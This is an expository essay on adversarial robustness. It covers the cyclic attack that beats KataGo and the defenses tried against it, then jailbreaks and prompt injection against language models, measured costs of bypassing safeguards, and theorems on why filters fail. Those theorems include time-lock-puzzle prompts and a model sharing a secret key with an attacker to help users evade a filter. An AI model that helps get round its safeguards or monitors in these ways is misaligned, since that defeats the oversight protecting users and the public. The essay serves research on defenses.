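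The adversary is otherwise a poor player that loses to human amateurs, but people can learn its one effective strategy. A Go expert among the researchers studied its games and then, without a program's help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot, the strongest available on a public Go server. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent almost every time.

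In ordinary play, the best human player needs a two-stone handicap to compete with KataGo, while someone who knows the cyclic attack can give a KataGo bot nine stones and still win. The Korean journalist 강성전 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026. Shin received a two-stone handicap, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). The handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin also had five hours for each game, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move.

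KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. A rating cannot express this cycle because it is a single number, which implies that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. KataGo's rating measures its average skill against the opponents it normally meets and provides little information about its worst case.

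Go looked like a game in which average skill would carry over to the worst case. In self-play, a program always faces an opponent that is trying to win, and idealized versions of self-play provably converge on a strategy that nobody can exploit. Enthusiasts and professionals had also used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited either weakness before.

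### Three defenses

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded first, and from December 2022 he started 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of its 50 games against the retrained program, even when KataGo was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games with KataGo at 4,096 visits.

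In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later versions of KataGo that had received more of this training. They also built two defenses.

One defense was iterated adversarial training. Each of its nine rounds trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. KataGo played about 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The final version lost only a few percent of its games against the adversaries it had already faced.

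The other defense, by Tseng and colleagues, replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch. A convolutional network combines information from small neighborhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that KataGo's had learned a local rule for judging whether a group was safe, which failed on large groups. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues estimated that theirs played as well as the best humans at 32,768 visits. At 512 visits, it lost 2.5% of its games against the original adversary, which it had not trained against.

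The defenses therefore held up well against the old attack, but newly trained adversaries beat all three. The table shows the new adversaries' win rates at different amounts of search by the defended program. The last column gives each adversary's training compute as a share of the defended program's.

| Defended program | New adversary | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
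| KataGo, December 2023 | cyclic | — | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 91% | — | — | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | — | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, from the same series | — | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | — | 5% |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | — | — | 78% | 467% |

The compute figures include the compute used to train the older adversary from which each new one started. The transformer's figure is so high because the transformer itself had received little training. The extra training needed to beat it took about 410 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), compared with 563 to train the transformer.

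Only the "gift" adversary exploited a different kind of weakness. KataGo needlessly let it capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped KataGo from taking a stone back. The others used variants of the ring, with different shapes inside it. To a person, these variants are all the same trick, and anyone who can stop one can almost certainly stop the rest. KataGo did not generalize this way. After Wu added positions from the two December 2023 adversaries to its training, the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary's at 512 visits fell from 91% to zero. But the next cyclic adversary still beat the May 2024 version most of the time.

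The nine rounds of training also made KataGo somewhat weaker in ordinary play. With equal search, the original version beat the final one in 66% of games. Tseng and colleagues point out that this trade-off is not inherent to Go, since a perfect player would be both strong and impossible to exploit.

### Explanations that Go rules out

The concentration theorems concern how far an attacker must move an input to reach an error or change a classifier's answer. They do not apply here, because the adversary in Go alters no input and has no distance limit. Invalid inputs can't explain the losses either, because the program has still lost the game, whatever the board looks like.

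A robust player is possible, because Go is a finite game and therefore has an optimal strategy that no opponent can exploit. Computing that strategy is far from feasible, but resisting these attacks is much easier. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur can find the right defense virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the ring is captured. Good replies are therefore easy to find, but KataGo's training failed to teach them.

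The transformer's defeat shows that the convolutional design was not the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because a program that plays only itself may never reach the positions it misjudges. The design may still matter. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers, and cut the average success rate of the known cyclic attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But it left other adversarial strategies to future work. All three defenses that Tseng and colleagues studied had also done well against a known attack, so this result is weak evidence of how the hybrid would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

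If self-play is the cause, training against a varied population of opponents might help. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested two methods of this kind outside Go and found they made players harder to exploit than single-player training did. A new opponent trained against each fixed player still learned to win more than half the time.

### Whether the defenses raised the price of an attack

Three defenses in one game are a small sample, and all the defended programs learned mainly by self-play. The defensive effort was also modest. In the official version of KataGo, at most a few tenths of a percent of training games started from adversarial positions. The nine rounds of defensive training took 282 GPU-days in total, about 1.3% of the compute used for the original program.

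Even so, the defenses increased the compute that some attacks required. The separately trained adversary in the table started from an early version of the original adversary, before the cyclic attack emerged. After 1,401 GPU-days of training, it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The original adversary won 94% at the same amount of search after 1,206 GPU-days, against the 2022 KataGo with only the passing patch. More search also helps the defended programs more than it helped the undefended one. The original adversary won 82% of its games against the undefended KataGo even at a million visits, while at 65,536 visits the best new adversaries won 56% against the May 2024 version and 42% against the nine-round version.

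An attacker who starts from an existing cyclic adversary needs much less compute. Further training for 1,155 GPU-days produced the adversary that won 47% of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2023 KataGo. An adversary trained for another 1,098 GPU-days won 65% against the December 2023 version, and one trained for only 293 more won 75% against the May 2024 version. Chance and differences in the training schedule may explain part of the drop in compute, but there is no sign that KataGo was becoming harder to beat this way.

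The weakness may well persist. The Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017, as saying that people can now beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately stupid, messy moves, even after giving the program a nine-stone handicap. His claim was a remark on a livestream in August 2026, not the result of a test.

Tseng and colleagues still think a fully robust Go program may be possible. Defending against any one fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large enough collection of attacks might work. Finding the attacks is harder. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose looking for ways to generate varied attacks with less compute, and for training methods that let a program learn more from each attack.

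## Safeguards for language models

Attacks on language models have no natural perturbation budget either, because an attacker can type anything, just as the Go adversary can make any legal move. But no rule determines whether an answer is harmful in the way that the rules of Go determine who won.

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as for help making a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads for a user, such as a web page or an email, so that the model acts against that user. A 2025 re-evaluation of a dozen published defenses against such attacks found that adaptive attacks beat most of them. Theorists have also published proofs that certain kinds of safeguard must fail, so both kinds of evidence seen earlier with images are accumulating again.

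### What changed from images

*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that the new problems are less clearly defined than the old ones and harder to solve and evaluate. Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defenses, are co-authors.

An attack on an image classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a computer can check. Whether a language model's answer is harmful has no formal definition, so researchers usually use another language model as a judge. Some judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as harmful, even if it is useless. An attack that fools the model may also fool the judge, which then counts the attack as a failure. A designer can also build the judge into the defense, which then blocks every answer the judge would flag and gets a perfect score.

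Image researchers needed a budget, a limit on how much an attacker could change an image, because a large enough change can alter the correct label. A language model should not explain how to build a bomb whatever the prompt, so researchers usually let the attacker write any prompt. This avoids the problem of CIFAR-10 images that no longer fit their labels. But without a budget, researchers lack the common scale they used to compare image defenses, and they cannot use certificates such as those from randomized smoothing, which require a stated budget.

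Text is also harder to search than images. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can only replace one token with another, so a gradient is a much poorer guide to what to try next. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ different 20-token prompts. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues wrote that human experts still found better attacks than automated methods did, the reverse of the situation with images. AI agents have since improved the automated methods.

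When an attack with an unlimited budget fails against an image model, researchers can take the failure as a sign that their test is faulty. Schwinn and colleagues point out that researchers lack this warning sign with language models, because automated attacks often fail even when the model has no special defense and the attacker has no limits.

Schwinn and colleagues want researchers to work on simpler problems that they can measure, testing one kind of harm at a time on open models that others can also test. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a safety failure, although not every developer trains its models to avoid it. A score that combines this with other kinds of harm mixes a developer's design choice with a model's weakness under attack. Similar simplification in the image field made progress measurable but did not produce a solution.

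The vagueness also makes a defense's successes harder to interpret than its failures. A clearly harmful answer proves that the defense failed, but a defense may pass its tests because the attack was weak or the judge was lenient.

### The cost of a bypass

Robust accuracy is an awkward measure for these safeguards because a single universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests, can defeat nearly all of a model's protection. Some testers therefore measure how much work it takes to find one.

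The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarizes two years of government testing. The Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, and the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information about as accurately as a similar model without safeguards. But bypassing safeguards had come to take more work. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the older system's safeguards, using a publicly known weakness. The newer system took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak.

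The Institute credits additional layers of protection, including better refusal training, programs that monitor conversations as they happen, and faster fixes for jailbreaks. Eykholt and colleagues had complained that image researchers neglected such protection around the model.

Two systems are too few to establish a trend, and the gains are uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the UK AI Security Institute's work, reports that breaking the safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Times for the latest models from different companies ranged from about half an hour to about five hours. Models with published parameters were 15 times easier to break. Those models come closest to the white-box condition under which researchers tested image defenses, and the Institute reports much less progress on them. Much of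 the improvement therefore depends on the company keeping control of the model.

The Institute also found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attack. It attributes the strength of safeguards mainly to the effort companies put into them. If so, some safeguards were broken quickly more because companies invested too little in them than because the problem is hard.

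In 2026, according to the technology news site The Decoder, the Institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had identified for tests of its GPT-5.5 model. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the Institute from checking the final version. In July, the research organization FAR.AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) what it would cost to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

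| System | Type of misuse | Cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Older of two systems, 2024–2025 | biological | 10 minutes of expert time |
| Newer of the two, six months later | biological | over 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5, 2026 | cyber | 6 hours |
| Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, July 2026 | chemical, biological or cyber | under $300 each |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | chemical, biological or cyber | none found below an estimated $14,000 |

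These figures are not directly comparable because the testers used different methods and requests and had different levels of access. Even for one model family, the figures can support different conclusions. The security vendor Penligent writes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 describes universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of the Institute's testing up to launch, some of which took only hours. But the Institute had extensive "grey-box" access, meaning it knew more about the system than an ordinary user would. GPT-5.6 Sol may therefore be easy for a well-informed expert to break even if it is hard for an outsider.

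Like robust accuracy, the measured effort of a bypass depends on who has tried. One team needed seven hours, but a better team or an automated attacker might need less. The figure also excludes repair time, which matters as much as discovery time because others can copy a published universal jailbreak with almost no effort until the company fixes the weakness.

Safeguards can also reject legitimate requests. Rando and colleagues note that a designer can make a model perfectly safe by having it refuse everything. For image classifiers, clean accuracy would reveal this, but people use language models for so many purposes that no fixed test set can serve as an equivalent check. An increase from 10 minutes to seven hours is therefore clear progress only if the model does not also refuse many more legitimate requests. The UK AI Security Institute suggests that misuse that resembles few legitimate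 requests may be easier to block without hurting ordinary users, which may be one reason biological safeguards improved first.

The Institute expects dangerous capabilities to eventually become cheaper and spread to less protected models, and argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can provide time to prepare. A safeguard that eventually fails can still be worth having for that purpose. This aim is more modest than that of cryptography, where a defense that an expert can break in a day is considered a failure.

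### A small probability of bad behavior

Three sets of theorems suggest that some failures will always remain. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that a language model assigns a probability to every possible text. They assume that this distribution P is a mixture of two components:

P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊

P₋ behaves badly on average whatever text comes before, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training may make α tiny without making it zero. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 for very bad behavior to +1 for very good. If P₋ never averages above some negative score γ, they prove that a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average below γ + ε. The number of sentences this prompt needs is at most about:

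(1/β) · ( log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 )

The proof treats the prompt as evidence about which component is producing the text. A sentence typical of P₋ raises the log-odds of P₋ by more than β on average. After enough such sentences, the model continues almost exactly as P₋ would.

Wolf and colleagues estimated from experiments on Llama models that log(1/α) might be 18 to 30 and β might be 5 to 20. With values of 20 and 10, the bad component's weight is about two in a billion. For ε = 0.1, the formula gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad component another billion times rarer would add only about two sentences. If the system instead generates 1,000 answers and shows the user the best, the bound rises by less than one sentence.

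Wolf and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 that its developer had trained to behave well, and its behavior deteriorated after about the predicted number of sentences. They could not extract the model's true bad component, so they substituted a copy of the model trained to behave badly. They also studied only matters of attitude, such as agreeableness, and not dangerous technical help.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption that P₋ stays bad after any text, however long. If a model behaves well on average whatever comes before, its average score over a long enough text is almost certain to be better than P₋'s, so no fixed positive α can satisfy the equation. Such a model is therefore consistent with the theorem. The theorem shows that making a persistent bad component rarer is not enough, but leaves open whether training can remove it.

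Of the three sets of theorems, this one is the most informative about the effort an attack takes, because it puts an upper limit on the length of the prompt an attacker needs. Wolf and colleagues infer that a cap on prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard. But in their experiments β was about five times larger after safety training than before, which would shorten the prompt required. They offer this only as a hint that such training might make bad behavior rarer but easier to trigger. The theorem implies very little about ordinary use, since the model in the example starts in its bad component about twice in a billion texts. The theorem also does not cover a separate program that blocks the prompt or the answer.

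### Filters that are faster than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) considers a company that doesn't trust a language model and uses a separate program to filter out harmful prompts. The filter's designer can experiment with the model but can't look inside it. Ball and colleagues prove that for some models, every such filter fails if it runs much faster than the model, because an attacker can write prompts that draw out harmful answers but that no filter this fast can tell from innocent ones.

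The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but slow to solve. In the standard version, the solver has to square a number r over and over, t times in all, keeping only the remainder after division by n:

r^(2ᵗ) mod n

The puzzle's maker chose n as the product of two primes, p and q, and can use them to shorten the calculation by first replacing the exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). If n = 5 × 7 = 35, r = 2 and t = 5, someone who does not know the primes squares five times and gets 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11. The maker divides 2⁵ = 32 by 4 × 6 = 24, keeps the remainder 8, and computes 2⁸ = 256, which also leaves 11. With large primes and a t in the trillions, the maker still needs only a few thousand multiplications. Cryptographers believe everyone else has to do all the squarings one after another, and that extra processors would not help.

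In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request with the puzzle's solution as the key. An ordinary text generator chooses its words partly at random. The attacker replaces its random numbers with the puzzle and the encrypted request, which look just as random, so the resulting prompt reads like any other. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers both from the prompt, solves the puzzle and answers the request, but the filter does not have time to solve the puzzle.

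The theorem therefore assumes that the filter is much weaker than the model and that the model has a very peculiar ability. Ball and colleagues defend the first assumption by asking why anyone would use the untrusted model if an equally powerful and trustworthy filter were available. They concede that the model may be contrived, but point out that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have appeared in real systems before. In 2016 a thief used one to steal more than $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network. They also prove that if the model shares a secret key with the attacker, no efficient filter works, even one more powerful than the model. This result would matter if a model were helping its users evade the filter.

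For filters that check answers, the proof constructs both the model and the standard of harm. An answer counts as harmful if it contains a hidden message that neither the filter nor the model can evaluate in reasonable time. This standard might fit a business plan whose damage appears only years later, but it does not fit a readable recipe for a poison. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize.

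For the model in the proof, the attacker can cause as many failures as desired, because producing harmful prompts takes little computation. The theorem gives no failure rate for any other model. Bubeck and colleagues' cryptographic classification task had the same limitation. Ball and colleagues conclude that external filters cannot make AI safe, which is correct if "safe" means a guarantee that covers every possible model. Finding out whether the filters on a particular product work requires testing. The general worry about weak filters has some practical support, because the UK AI Security Institute warns that a monitor can miss exchanges that a more capable model understands.

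### Rewriting every prompt

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study a program that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. They give every prompt x a score f(x) for how far the model's response departs from good behavior, and call the prompt safe if the score is below a threshold τ. They prove that no rewriting rule D can have all three of these properties:

- **Continuity:** similar prompts have similar rewrites.
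- **Preserved usefulness:** D leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- **Completeness:** every rewritten prompt is safe.

The theorem assumes that f is continuous and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning in one piece, and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. A line shows why the theorem holds. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The rule must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged, so by continuity it must also leave 0.5 unchanged. But 0.5 is not below the threshold, so the rule is incomplete.

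A computer has checked the proof, so only its relevance is in doubt. The theorem depends crucially on the assumption of continuity. A rule that leaves values below 0.5 unchanged and replaces all others with 0 is complete and preserves usefulness, but it is discontinuous at 0.5. Any filter that blocks some prompts and passes others is discontinuous in the same way. Bhatt and colleagues state that their theorem does not cover such filters, safety training, checks on the model's answers or human review, which together make up most of the safeguards that companies use.

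Real prompts are also separate strings of text with gaps between them. Bhatt and colleagues correctly answer that one can always draw a continuous surface through the scores of a finite set of prompts. But the point where the rule fails may then lie in a gap, where there is no prompt for an attacker to type. They also prove a version for finite sets, in which a complete rule that preserves usefulness must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A designer can easily accept this. The rule could, for example, replace every dangerous prompt with the same harmless one.

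The guaranteed failure may also be trivial. Under the theorem, some prompt scores exactly τ, but if the company sets τ low enough, the response to that prompt may be a polite refusal. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the result would then be true but harmless. They also prove a lower bound on how much of the space scores within ε of the threshold. In n dimensions, the bound is the volume of a ball of radius ε/(4L), where L is the fastest rate at which the score can change. At a radius of 0.1, that volume is about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in ten dimensions, and it shrinks further as dimensions are added. In the image theorems, by contrast, adding dimensions makes a larger share of inputs vulnerable.

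A stronger theorem guarantees that some prompts stay clearly unsafe if the score rises more steeply near the boundary than the rewriting can lower it. Bhatt and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, by scoring 82 cells on a grid of prompt styles, 66 of which were unsafe. For one smooth rewriting rule, the theorem predicted that three cells would stay unsafe, and all three did. But the rule shifted prompts almost parallel to the boundary, so it made them little safer, and 65 other cells were also unsafe. They also simulated rules that jump, which the theorem does not cover. When such a rule could move a prompt up to eight steps across the grid, no unsafe cells remained.

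## What each kind of evidence established across the cases

The table compares the eight cases, from the ICLR 2018 defenses to the safeguards on language models. The "wider inference" is a conclusion someone might draw that goes beyond what the evidence established. In several cases, people did draw it.

| Case | Claim at issue | Methods or data covered | What researchers showed | Wider inference | How it fared |
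|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 defenses | These defenses withstand white-box attacks | Nine conference papers | Seven hid the gradient, and attackers broke six of those completely | Robustness is probably impossible | Weak: the failures shared a cause, and adversarial training held |
| Retests from 2020 on | Defenses tested with adaptive attacks are sound | Thirteen conference papers, then a few later defenses | Attackers got past all thirteen | The field has stalled | Partly right: gains slowed after 2020 but continued until 2024 |
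| Adversarial training | Training on worst cases gives real robustness | CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy rose from 44% to 74% | Scale stops helping near 90% | Untested: the estimate extends a curve over nine orders of magnitude |
| Inevitability theorems | Every classifier has adversarial examples | All classifiers, on data that is spread out enough | True where the assumptions hold | Photographs are spread out enough | Measurements on real images contradict it |
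| Measurements of real images | Concentration explains why classifiers are weak | CIFAR-10 and other collections | The data allow up to 93.7% robust accuracy or more | Someone can train such a classifier | Open |
| Randomized smoothing | Smoothing cannot certify large ℓ∞ changes in high dimensions | Schemes that use only the probability of the answer | The certified radius shrinks as 1/√d | No method can certify large images | Unsupported: other kinds of certificate escape the limit |
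| Go | Defenses can make superhuman programs robust | Three defenses in one game | New adversaries beat all three | No Go program can be robust | False in principle, open in practice |
| Language-model safeguards | Safeguards stop misuse | A dozen defenses, several commercial systems, three sets of theorems | Attackers beat most of the defenses, and the theorems cover special cases | Every safeguard fails quickly | Doubtful: one newer system took seven hours to bypass, an older one 10 minutes |

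The inevitability theorems cover every classifier but only some kinds of data. Attackers tested the broken defenses on real images, but the failures are evidence only about the methods the designers tried.

Whether a theorem applies is easier to check, because its assumptions are explicit. The main inevitability theorems appeared in 2018, and by 2021 Prescott and colleagues had measured standard image collections well enough to rule out concentration as the main cause of classifiers' weakness on them. Researchers cannot check in the same way whether the broken defenses are typical of untried ones, because there is no list of untried ideas to sample from. The inevitability theorems therefore have a fairly clear verdict in the last column, while the inferences from failed defenses are mostly still in dispute.

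The theorems and the failed defenses also supported each other less than they seemed to. A theorem that explained a run of failures would make both more convincing, but the defenses of 2018 failed because they hid gradients, which the theorems don't involve. Fawzi and colleagues' bound allowed a network to be about fifty times as robust as the one they tested. Someone who treated the theorems and the failures as two pieces of evidence for the same fact would have been overconfident.

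### How much thirty failures should count

Carlini and colleagues counted just over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work had shown to be ineffective. A small calculation shows how much a number like that can prove. Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that the problem can and cannot be solved, where solving it means building a classifier about as robust as people are. If the problem is unsolvable, every attempt fails. If it is solvable, each independent attempt succeeds with probability p. After k independent failures, Bayes's rule gives:

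P(unsolvable) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)ᵏ)

With p = 2%, a solvable problem would still be unsolved after thirty attempts 55% of the time, so thirty failures raise the probability that it is unsolvable from 50% to about 65%. If the thirty attempts are variants of three ideas, and all the variants of an idea succeed or fail together, k is 3 and the probability rises only to 51.5%. The table gives results for other success rates. The last column is for the case where attackers tested and broke all 211 distinct defenses that have public code, and those defenses were independent.

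| Chance of success per attempt, if solvable | 3 failures | 30 failures | 211 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50.1% | 50.8% | 55.3% |
| 2% | 51.5% | 64.7% | 98.6% |
| 20% | 66.1% | 99.9% | practically 100% |

The same thirty failures can therefore justify anything from near-indifference to near-certainty, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured.

A count of broken defenses can overstate the number of independent attempts. Tramèr and colleagues tried to choose thirteen different defenses but later found that some of them could fail in similar ways. When they sorted their attacks by recurring theme, one theme, attacking the whole defense instead of a part of it, appeared in seven of the thirteen. Defenses that look quite different on paper may therefore not be independent. They are independent only if the reason one failed would not also have defeated the next.

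The other unknown is p, which depends on how good the attempts were. A defense that only hides the gradient will fail whether or not robust classifiers exist, so its failure is no evidence of whether the problem is solvable.

The calculation also treats success as all or nothing, so adversarial training counts as another failure because it falls short of human performance. But a method that improves from 44% to 74% is more likely if the problem is solvable, so the improvement should be weighed against the failures. The calculation also can't distinguish a problem with no solution from one whose solution takes more resources to find than anyone has, since we would expect attempts to fail in either case.

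How much a theorem raises the probability that a problem is unsolvable depends on how likely its assumptions are to hold. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that photographs meet a theorem's assumptions, and thinks the problem is equally likely to be solvable or unsolvable if they don't. The probability that it is unsolvable is then 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. If a good measurement reduces the 40% to 1%, the total falls to 50.5%, which removes almost all of the increase due to the theorem. Similarly, finding that thirty failures had three causes lowers the probability based on the track record from 65% back to 51.5%.

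### Problems of unknown difficulty

A fixed success rate is the least realistic part of the example. In 2013 nobody could have known whether robustness would take ten serious attempts or a million. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, studied how to prioritize research problems whose difficulty is this uncertain. *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (Cotton-Barratt, 2014) derives a formula for the expected benefit of each dollar spent on such research. A later summary, *Project overview* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015), uses fusion energy as an example and approximates the returns to research in many fields as logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of total effort brings the same amount of progress.

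Returns are logarithmic if a problem's difficulty is equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude. For robustness, we can keep the even odds that the problem is unsolvable and assume that, if it is solvable, the number of attempts required is equally likely to be between 1 and 10, 10 and 100, and so on up to a million.

Thirty attempts cover about a quarter of that range on a logarithmic scale, so thirty failures raise the probability that the problem is unsolvable only to 57%. The next thirty attempts have about a 3% chance of success. But if researchers made a thousand times as many attempts, their chance of success would be about 29%. If all of those failed too, the probability that the problem is unsolvable would rise to 80%.

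These figures depend on the arbitrary ceiling of a million attempts, but the general pattern does not. When difficulty is very uncertain, past failures are some evidence about efforts of a similar size and little evidence about much larger ones. A planner who replaced the range with its midpoint on the logarithmic scale, a thousand attempts, would wrongly conclude that the next thirty attempts had no chance of success. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a forum post that builds on Cotton-Barratt's assumption of logarithmic progress, warns against this kind of shortcut.

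### Barriers in complexity theory and physics

Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has several well-known results that, like the limit on randomized smoothing, apply to a method. They concern whether P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, equals NP, the class whose solutions it can check quickly. (Quickly means in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size.) Almost all experts believe that the classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Aaronson's 2014 essay *The Scientific Case for P≠NP* names three barriers to a proof: relativization, natural proofs and algebrization.

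An oracle is an imaginary device that answers some kind of question instantly. Many proofs in complexity theory relativize, meaning they remain valid if every program gets access to the same oracle, whatever the oracle does. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P equal to NP and another that makes them different. No proof that relativizes can settle whether P equals NP, because it would have to reach the same conclusion with both oracles.

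Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich described the natural-proofs barrier in the 1990s. To show that some function is hard to compute, a mathematician might look for an easily checked property that most functions have but no easily computed function has. Anyone who found such a property could use it to break cryptography. Pseudo-random functions would lack it because they are easy to compute, and truly random functions would usually have it, so anyone could tell the two apart by checking for it. No such property can therefore exist if strong pseudo-random functions exist. Bubeck and colleagues used a similar assumption to build a classification task that no fast classifier can solve.

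Both barriers rule out a family of methods but leave the question open. They also show researchers what properties a new method needs. Around 1990, complexity theorists found important non-relativizing proofs, which replace logical formulas with polynomials. In 2008, a third barrier, algebrization, showed that those techniques cannot settle P versus NP either. The smoothing theorems similarly point designers toward alternatives such as Lipschitz networks.

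A barrier can even make a track record of failure weaker evidence of intractability. If a proof technique cannot settle P versus NP, its past failures were bound to happen whether or not a proof exists. In the Bayesian example, those attempts had p = 0. Aaronson similarly argues that the barriers explain why existing tools have not produced a proof, even if one exists.

In physics, impossibility results of this kind are called no-go theorems. The philosopher of physics Radin Dardashti argues that physicists have often taken them as reasons to give up a goal, when a no-go theorem proves only that the goal conflicts with a particular set of assumptions. In a standard example, Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula proved in 1967 that the symmetries of space and time can combine with the internal symmetries of particles only in a trivial way, if all the symmetries fit a mathematical structure called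 a Lie algebra. In the 1970s physicists tried a more general structure and found supersymmetry, which does combine space-time symmetries with others. The theorem had not ruled out supersymmetry, though experiments have not found it in nature.

Shafahi and colleagues listed the ways a real problem might escape their theorem, much as Dardashti recommends. The first, that real classes might be very dense, is the one later measurements supported.

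### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Complexity theory offers a very recent test of a claim of intractability that rested on a track record. The 3-SAT problem asks whether n on-off switches can be set to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named position. There are 2ⁿ settings to try. Researchers had found shortcuts that cut this to roughly 1.31ⁿ, but the time still grew exponentially. *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许悦, 2026) recounts that in 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no shortcut could avoid this exponential growth. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis rules out any algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in time 2^o(n), where the exponent o(n) grows more slowly than n.

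The hypothesis had better support than a count of failures. In the 2014 essay, Aaronson pointed to a series of near misses. In one, he and two colleagues had found a fairly fast way to approximate the value of games in a certain two-player family, and a way to convert 3-SAT into such a game. Together, the results solve 3-SAT in time 2^O(n), no better than trying every setting of the variables. If either result had been moderately stronger, they would have broken the hypothesis. The proofs had nothing in common, yet they fell short by matching amounts, and Aaronson had seen the same thing happen in many other areas. He argued that such coincidences would be mysterious unless 3-SAT required exponential time.

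Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), two complexity theorists who write a blog together, covered OpenAI's refutation in the last week of October. On October 25, the day before OpenAI announced it, they had published a post titled "When is it plausible that a result is optimal?" Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed on October 27. An internal Claude model had found the paper's core algorithm on October 16, writing 14 million tokens with no human input. Both results have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. OpenAI asked Ryan Williams of MIT to lead an outside effort to understand and check its result, and he recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi. Impagliazzo called the first version they received completely unreadable.

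The track record was a good guide to roughly how hard 3-SAT is, but not to the exact boundary. According to Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes time that grows roughly as exp(n/√log n), so the exponent is smaller than n by a factor that grows extremely slowly. The near misses of 2014 would have given far smaller exponents, such as √n · log n or n^(2/3). A slightly weaker hypothesis, for instance that the exponent must grow faster than n^0.99, is consistent with the new algorithms and would explain most of the coincidences just as well.

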